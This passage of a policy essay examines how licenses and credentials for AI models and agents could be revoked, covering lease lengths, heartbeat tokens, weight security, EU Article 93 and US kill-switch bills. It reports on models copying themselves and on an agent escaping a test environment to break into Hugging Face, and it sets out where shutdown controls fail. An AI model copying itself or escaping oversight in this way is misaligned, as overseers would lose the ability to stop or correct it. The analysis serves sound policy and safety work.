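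| Lease | Renewed every | Longest use after revocation | Outage that stops the first holders | Outage that stops everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 160 hours | 72 hours | 160 hours | 88 hours | 160 hours |

The longest a holder can keep using the software after its lease is revoked always equals the length of outage that would stop every holder. A shorter lease therefore reduces use after revocation but lets a shorter outage stop everyone, and a longer lease does the reverse. Renewing early also increases the average use after revocation. A holder who renews a one-hour lease just before it expires has 30 minutes left on average when the issuer revokes it, while one who renews every half hour has 45.

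The 40-second lease matches the setting that *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) recommends. In one experiment, Deochake stopped a main agent while five sub-agents were working. With one-hour tokens, the sub-agents made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeat credentials on a somewhat shorter setting, they made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and none after that.

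Very short leases also stop honest agents when a message gets lost. In Deochake's simulation of a network that lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 1.11% of requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old, and 0.15% when the limit was 30 seconds. The services also need accurate clocks. If a service's clock ran 30 seconds slow, a revoked agent could keep working for 70 seconds instead of 40.

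The 160-hour lease is Let's Encrypt's six-day web certificate. ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, recommends in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that websites renew these certificates every two to three days. A website that does so can get through an outage of more than three days. Even so, McPherrin (2026) wrote in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default, because not every website was ready for such a short lifetime.

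Longer leases reduce renewal traffic, but the added benefit shrinks quickly as leases lengthen. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied in 1989, a ten-second lease removed 90% of the checking traffic for files that only one computer used. An AI company would have to measure its own traffic, but it may not need leases of many hours to limit the load on its servers.

Microsoft's experience is the best argument against relying on short leases. Its login service normally issues tokens that last an hour. When the company tried shorter ones, it found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". For some services, including email, it now lets tokens last up to 28 hours and sends out a notice when an administrator revokes someone's access. The notice usually takes effect almost immediately, but can take up to 15 minutes.

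When revocation notices arrive, 28-hour access can be cut off faster than a one-hour lease, and it also tolerates longer outages. If a notice never arrived, a revoked user could presumably keep access for the rest of the 28 hours, much as the gateways in the agent test kept accepting requests after they lost their connection. Notices are the better tool for ordinary revocations, and expiry limits the damage when a notice fails to arrive.

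Expiry also has to be checked every time the permission is used. After a browser has connected to a website once, it can resume the session later without repeating all the opening steps. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) found that browsers didn't recheck the certificate when they resumed a session. A dishonest server could offer a session key valid for seven days and extend it at each visit, so a regular visitor might go on trusting the server long after its six-day certificate had expired.

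### No second permission under a new name

Revocation achieves little if the holder can apply again under another name. The owner of a blocked agent can do this unless the issuer knows who is applying. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network in which agents can find and verify one another, distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one. It lets the network's own policies determine whether a revoked party may get a new credential. That seems unavoidable, because no signature can show that two applicants are the same person.

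Certificates for well-known websites are an exception. A thief who has stolen a bank's key can easily get a certificate for another domain, but that certificate is no use for impersonating the bank. Revocation can therefore work even when new certificates are easy to get, if the holder wants a particular name.

### Keeping the issuer's keys secret

Anyone who has the key that signs permissions can create new permissions, as the HDCP leak showed. In Deochake's system, a thief with a main agent's signing key could keep producing heartbeats until somebody replaced the matching public key at every service. Replacing those keys takes a network connection, which heartbeats were supposed to make unnecessary. Deochake would therefore keep the signing key in protected hardware.

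Having several license issuers makes it easier to stop trusting one, as browser makers did with the certificate issuer Entrust. A hosted model needs no signed license, since the provider can switch it off.

### Replacements that let the issuer act

DigiCert delayed its revocations because too many customers couldn't install new certificates in time. Similar delays are likely with AI agents that do important work. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt's warning that stopping an agent may be impractical when doing so would cause a large economic loss. Notion avoided the problem in June 2026 by switching its customers' agents to an older model.

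Issuers also have to allow for their own mistakes. A few weeks before the 2020 outage, Apple temporarily revoked HP's certificate, and HP's printer software stopped working for many Mac users. Howard Oakley, who writes The Eclectic Light Company's blog, called the revocation accidental and noted that Macs could block software within minutes of a certificate being revoked. Issuers want that speed against malware, but it left almost no time to catch this error.

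Some issuers act without waiting for replacements, as Logisticon and Anthropic did. This condition matters most for an issuer that is free to wait and is accountable to its customers.

### Four situations

The next table applies the seven conditions to AI models and agents as they are in December 2026.

| Condition | Hosted model | Agent with outside accounts | Weights on known customers' machines | Weights released, stolen or self-copied |
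|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can identify or count the copies | Yes | If each agent has its own credential | Customers yes, extra copies no | No |
| It depends on something others control | Yes, the provider's servers | For outside actions, not for running | Only with an online key or a split model | Only on machines and power, which others may control |
| Somebody checks and refuses by default | Yes | Some services do | Only if the developer built it in | No |
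| Permission expires unless renewed | Not needed | Many tokens do, many keys don't | In some products | No |
| No new permission under another name | Partly, as customers can open new accounts | Rarely | Mostly, as the developer knows its customers | A copy needs no permission to run |
| The issuer's keys stay secret | Needs no license key, but the weights must stay secret | Depends on each issuer | Yes, but owners may extract keys from their machines | There is no key to protect |
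| Users can replace what they lose | Often, with another model | Depends on the work | Slowly | Holders can keep what they have |

A hosted model already meets nearly all the conditions. Identity checks would let the provider cut off one group of customers without cutting off everyone. All of this depends on the weights staying on the provider's servers, so a stolen copy belongs in the last column as soon as it leaves them.

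For agents with outside accounts, the missing pieces could probably be built with existing technology. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping each agent's key in secure hardware and giving the agent only short-lived tokens. An agent could not pass on more authority than it had, and a revocation at the company's login service would destroy the keys that depended on it. Parts of this are already becoming available. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post from Microsoft on instantly revoking the tokens that programs use. Microsoft's earlier system dealt mainly with people.

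Even with better credentials, revocation can't take back information that an agent has already sent, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out. Zhu and Wang add that some services offer no reliable way to block late work or confirm that it has finished. If an agent has used such a service, nobody can prove that its old permission has stopped having effects.

On known customers' machines, a developer could combine encrypted weights with a short lease. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes leases of this kind for agents on supercomputers. Each machine regularly sends a signed report on its condition to a group of coordinators, which renew its lease if the report is clean. They remove a machine that stops renewing. A machine whose lease is about to run out contacts every coordinator it can reach, so one faulty coordinator can't block the renewal.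 A developer that copied this design could use fairly short leases without making its customers depend on a single server.

A customer determined to keep the model could still attack the hardware, as the TEE.fail researchers did.

Almost none of these conditions are met today for weights that have been released, stolen, or copied by the model itself. Outside services and cloud companies can refuse the copies they detect, though whether they must is a legal question. Licensed chips could eventually provide the missing check for large models, but not for models that run on ordinary computers.

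## What the law would have to provide

A cloud company that finds a revoked AI model on one of its servers can switch it off, but it may have no legal duty to do so. To enforce revocation against people who would rather ignore it, a legal system would need:

1. a license holder whom an authority can name and reach
2. an authority with the power to revoke
3. a duty on other companies to refuse service
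4. a power to order deletion, and a way to check it
5. a procedure that is both quick and fair
6. a way to act across borders

### Someone who holds the license

Revocation is easiest to enforce against a developer, which has an address and money to lose. It is nearly as easy to enforce against a deployer, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. A regulator could forbid a medical software firm to use a model for diagnosis and still let it use the same model to write letters.

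*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a narrow permission of this kind. An outside body would give an agent's developer an "autonomy certificate" describing how much the agent does without its user. The five levels range from the user directing the work to the user only watching. Developers choose the level when they design a product, so two products built on the same model could have different certificates. If an update made one of them stop asking for approval, the issuer could withdraw that product's certificate without affecting the other's.

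People who have downloaded a model are much harder to reach. Nobody has a list of them, so an authority could only publish a notice and hope they read it. Courts are reluctant to punish people for disobeying an order they didn't know about.

| Who has the copy | Whom a revocation can name | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company | Stop running and distributing the model |
| Deployer | The company | Stop one use, or change models |
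| Downloader | Usually nobody by name | Stop and delete, once the person has notice |
| Copy with no operator | Nobody | Nothing from the copy itself |

Courts can act without a known defendant. The Coreflood botnet order was against 13 unidentified people, and in maritime law a creditor can sue a ship instead of its owner. These orders work because somebody else can carry them out, such as a marshal who seizes the ship. A revocation addressed to no one can't stop a copy by itself, but it can change what other people are allowed to do. It could, for example, make renting a server to the copy unlawful.

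*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. It argues that today's technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has access to a service, but not who is legally responsible for it. A register would supply that information for agents whose owners sign up. It wouldn't help with unregistered agents that copy themselves, which the paper predicts will cause economic instability.

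### An authority with power to revoke

The clearest existing power is in Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the full text in *Article 93*.

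The Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 since August 2, 2026. A provider that ignores a request under it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities deal with AI systems, the products built on models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83* explains that these authorities can recall a high-risk system if its provider doesn't correct missing documents or registration.

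Releasing a model for free doesn't by itself exempt it from Article 93. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of making a model available alongside the article, and that definition includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights as part of its business would therefore be covered, but a hobbyist who reposts them probably wouldn't be.

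The Act is less clear about what recalling an open-weight model would involve. It defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return, removal from service or disabling, and does not define recall separately for models. If the same definition applies to models, a provider could arguably comply by taking down its download page and asking everyone to delete their copies, even if few people did.

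In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy and modified version "controlled by a developer", so it didn't cover copies on other people's computers. That limit was hard to avoid, since requiring developers to stop copies they couldn't reach would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires safety disclosures and incident reports but no shutdown capability.

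In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the federal government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October would make it hard to suspend a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's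 control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

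Requiring the risk to be imminent could exclude some very large risks. If experts see a 10% chance that a model will help someone carry out a $20 billion cyberattack in the next five years, the expected loss is $2 billion, but a judge might well find that the attack isn't imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

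The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the government act without going to court first. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House in July 2026. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, if the model cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned at least $500 million the year before. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off all users or suspend a single account. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after an incident that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or in which a model gained unauthorized access to its own weights.

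A company that only publishes weights would probably fall outside the bill, although the department would have to consider how developers release weights when it updated the definitions. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this could leave out a July 2026 incident in which an agent built on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. The government could reply that the bill defines such testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left.

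Congress had passed neither bill by December 4, 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three other proposals. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is licensing in the full sense. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.

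| Measure | Who decides | Which copies it reaches | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Those the provider can withdraw or recall | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Developer, with the state able to sue | Those the developer controls | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court | Depends on the court's order | Under revision |
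| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Mainly hosted copies | In committee |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Models awaiting release | Pending |

Any of the American bills could still fail. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Democrats will control the next Congress, but the president could veto a bill, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors light regulation.

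Some states are trying to restrict AI companies without a licensing law. Lau and colleagues describe Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate protection. A court order to stop using a model would have much the same effect as revoking a license, but it would apply only to OpenAI.

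### Companies that must refuse service

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models. Developers would register a model and tell the government about its training and abilities, and it would be unlawful to host or use an unregistered one. Removing a model from the registry would therefore oblige every cloud company and business user to stop hosting or using it, including those that had never dealt with the developer.

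A registry makes the regulator's job easier because large cloud companies are few and easy to find. A public registry could also serve as notice to suppliers that an agent has lost its authority.

A cloud company often can't tell which model a customer is running. A search for exact copies misses altered weights, and confidential computing keeps the company from reading the computer memory a customer is using. If the law punished companies for every unregistered model on their servers, they would have to inspect private work or turn away customers they couldn't inspect. A more reasonable law would require them to know who their customers are and to act when an authority identifies an account.

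The US Commerce Department proposed part of this in January 2024, in a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final. SB 1047 would have imposed a similar duty that also covered American customers. If a customer bought enough computing power to train one of the largest models, the cloud company would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, and be able to shut down whatever the customer was training or running.

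Both proposals were mainly about training, and someone running a copy of a finished model would rarely attract attention. SB 1047's threshold was 10²⁶ calculations. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the time it needs to reach that number is

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 7,900 years

One such chip can run Qwen3.6-27B, a model that copied itself in Palisade's tests. An identity check to catch revoked copies would therefore have to cover much smaller purchases, including those of many students and small firms. Banks already check the identity of ordinary customers, so a check this broad is conceivable, but a copy running on stolen machines would avoid it.

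### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies destroy trained models because the companies had misused data or used the technology unfairly.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used some customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that it had misled customers about face recognition and had kept photos after they closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission.

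The 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned face recognition that had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years and delete the images it had collected, along with any models derived from them.

The FTC relied largely on the companies' word that they had deleted the models. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. A sworn statement is a reasonable check on an established company, because the person who signs it could face serious consequences if it is false. It is weaker against accidents, because an honest manager can overlook a backup. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any technical inspection showing that the models were gone.

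The orders also did little about copies held by others. Everalbum's order didn't require its business customers to delete anything. Rite Aid had to tell outside companies that had received the images or models to delete them, but those companies weren't parties to the case. None of the three companies had published its models for anyone to download. All three settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have forced an unwilling company to destroy a model.

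The AI Kill Switch Act would require more checking. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would then verify this through an audit, data from the system, an on-site inspection or other forensic methods. The company would also have to preserve the weights instead of deleting them. Investigators may need them to find out what went wrong, and the company will need them if it wins an appeal.

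It makes sense to disable a model first and delete it later, because a shutdown can be reversed in a day, but deleting the last copy of the weights could destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of training. Until any appeal ends, the weights could stay encrypted, with an independent body holding the key. This wouldn't help with a model whose weights are already public.

### A procedure that is quick and fair

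The Administrative Procedure Act, the US statute that defines a license broadly, also limits how agencies can revoke one. An agency must normally give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it, unless the holder acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI model would probably qualify for an exception.

The act also has a rule that could interfere with leases. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal properly and on time, the old license doesn't expire until the agency has made a final decision. A federal agency that licensed AI chips for 30 days at a time couldn't lawfully end a license just by ignoring the renewal request. The chip would still stop working, but its owner could sue. Congress would have to write an exception into any law that relied on short leases.

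Export controls are exempt from these rules, which is one reason the Commerce Department could act against Anthropic's models so quickly in June 2026.

The European procedure for a model recall gives the provider more warning. Providers of general-purpose models have the procedural rights in an older product safety regulation, according to a recital reproduced in *Article 94*, a page on the AI Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under that regulation, an authority must give the provider at least ten working days to reply before it acts, unless the case is too urgent. The exception for urgent cases is essential, because a population of AI copies that doubled every three days would grow about 25-fold in those two weeks.

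The AI Kill Switch Act puts the hearing after the shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. A company shut down by mistake might wait a week for the department's answer and much longer for the court's. A faster court hearing would reduce the harm without delaying the shutdown.

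The bill doesn't compensate a company, or the customers who depended on its model, for a mistaken order. Paying for proven losses would be fairer and would give officials a reason to check their evidence. But if the money came out of the regulator's own budget, officials might hesitate in a real emergency. A separate fund, perhaps paid for by license fees, would reduce that problem.

Companies that carry out a revocation also need protection from lawsuits. When industry rules required DigiCert to revoke certificates, its customer Alegeus went to court to stop it. A cloud company that shut down a customer's model on a regulator's instructions could face a similar claim, or one for damages.

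American copyright law offers a model for this protection. A website that removes material in good faith after a copyright complaint is generally not liable to the user who posted it. To keep that protection, it must notify the user and, if the user objects, restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint can owe damages. A similar rule for AI models would protect cloud companies and give their customers a way to get removed models restored, though a regulator would need the power to block restoration while a court considered the case of a dangerous model.

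### Cooperation across borders

An Article 93 request can remove a model from the European market while the provider continues to offer it elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad where the law permits, but an order to shut down an American company's service doesn't bind a foreign company that has its own copy of the weights.

Countries already cooperate against computer crime under the Budapest Convention, which has more than 75 members. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night and can ask the others to preserve data. The convention is mainly about defining crimes and collecting evidence, so it doesn't require a member to delete an AI model whose license another country has revoked.

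Aviation has a system closer to what AI revocation would need. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognize one another's airworthiness certificates, provided the standards behind them meet an agreed minimum. An airliner that loses its certificate has few places to fly because other countries can refuse to let it land. But after its license is revoked, an AI model can still serve users around the world from one data center in a country that doesn't cooperate.

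An agreement among the countries with the most data centers could still make it much harder to run a large model after its license is revoked. The countries would have to agree on what evidence justifies revoking a license, and each would want some assurance that the others weren't using revocation to protect their own companies.

### The case against licensing AI models

A government that can revoke a license can also threaten to revoke it. A company that needed a license for every model would have more reason to stay on good terms with whoever was in office, and might avoid suing or criticizing the government. When Anthropic called for the government to have blocking powers in 2026, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

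Anthropic's October draft proposed putting a judge between the government and the company. Hashim accepts that a "capricious" executive branch had targeted Anthropic, but thinks the draft protects the company to the public's detriment. Independent review doesn't require such a high threshold. Congress could let a regulator act first, then require it to publish its evidence and persuade a judge within days.

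Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body that is supposed to regulate it. Large AI companies can pay for lawyers and safety tests that a new competitor can't afford, and they help write the rules. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Thresholds like the $500 million one in the AI Kill Switch Act exempt small companies, and using government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would weaken the incentive to please the companies being assessed. Neither measure would stop large companies from lobbying the regulator.

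Nobody yet has reliable tests for deciding which models deserve a license. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including the evaluations for severe risks, depend on methods that don't yet exist. A regulator without good tests could refuse safe models and approve dangerous ones. That risk is a stronger argument against requiring approval for every new model than against an emergency power, which officials can use after a model has caused serious harm.

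Licensing would probably also deprive society of some of the benefits of open models, because many researchers wouldn't bother to adapt one if they had to register the result. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. Such exemptions protect research, but a dangerous model offered for those uses could also spread.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But a law that also covered small models would reach many more ordinary users, most of whom pose little risk. People who meant to misuse a model would be the least likely to apply for a license, and their copies would be the hardest to take away.
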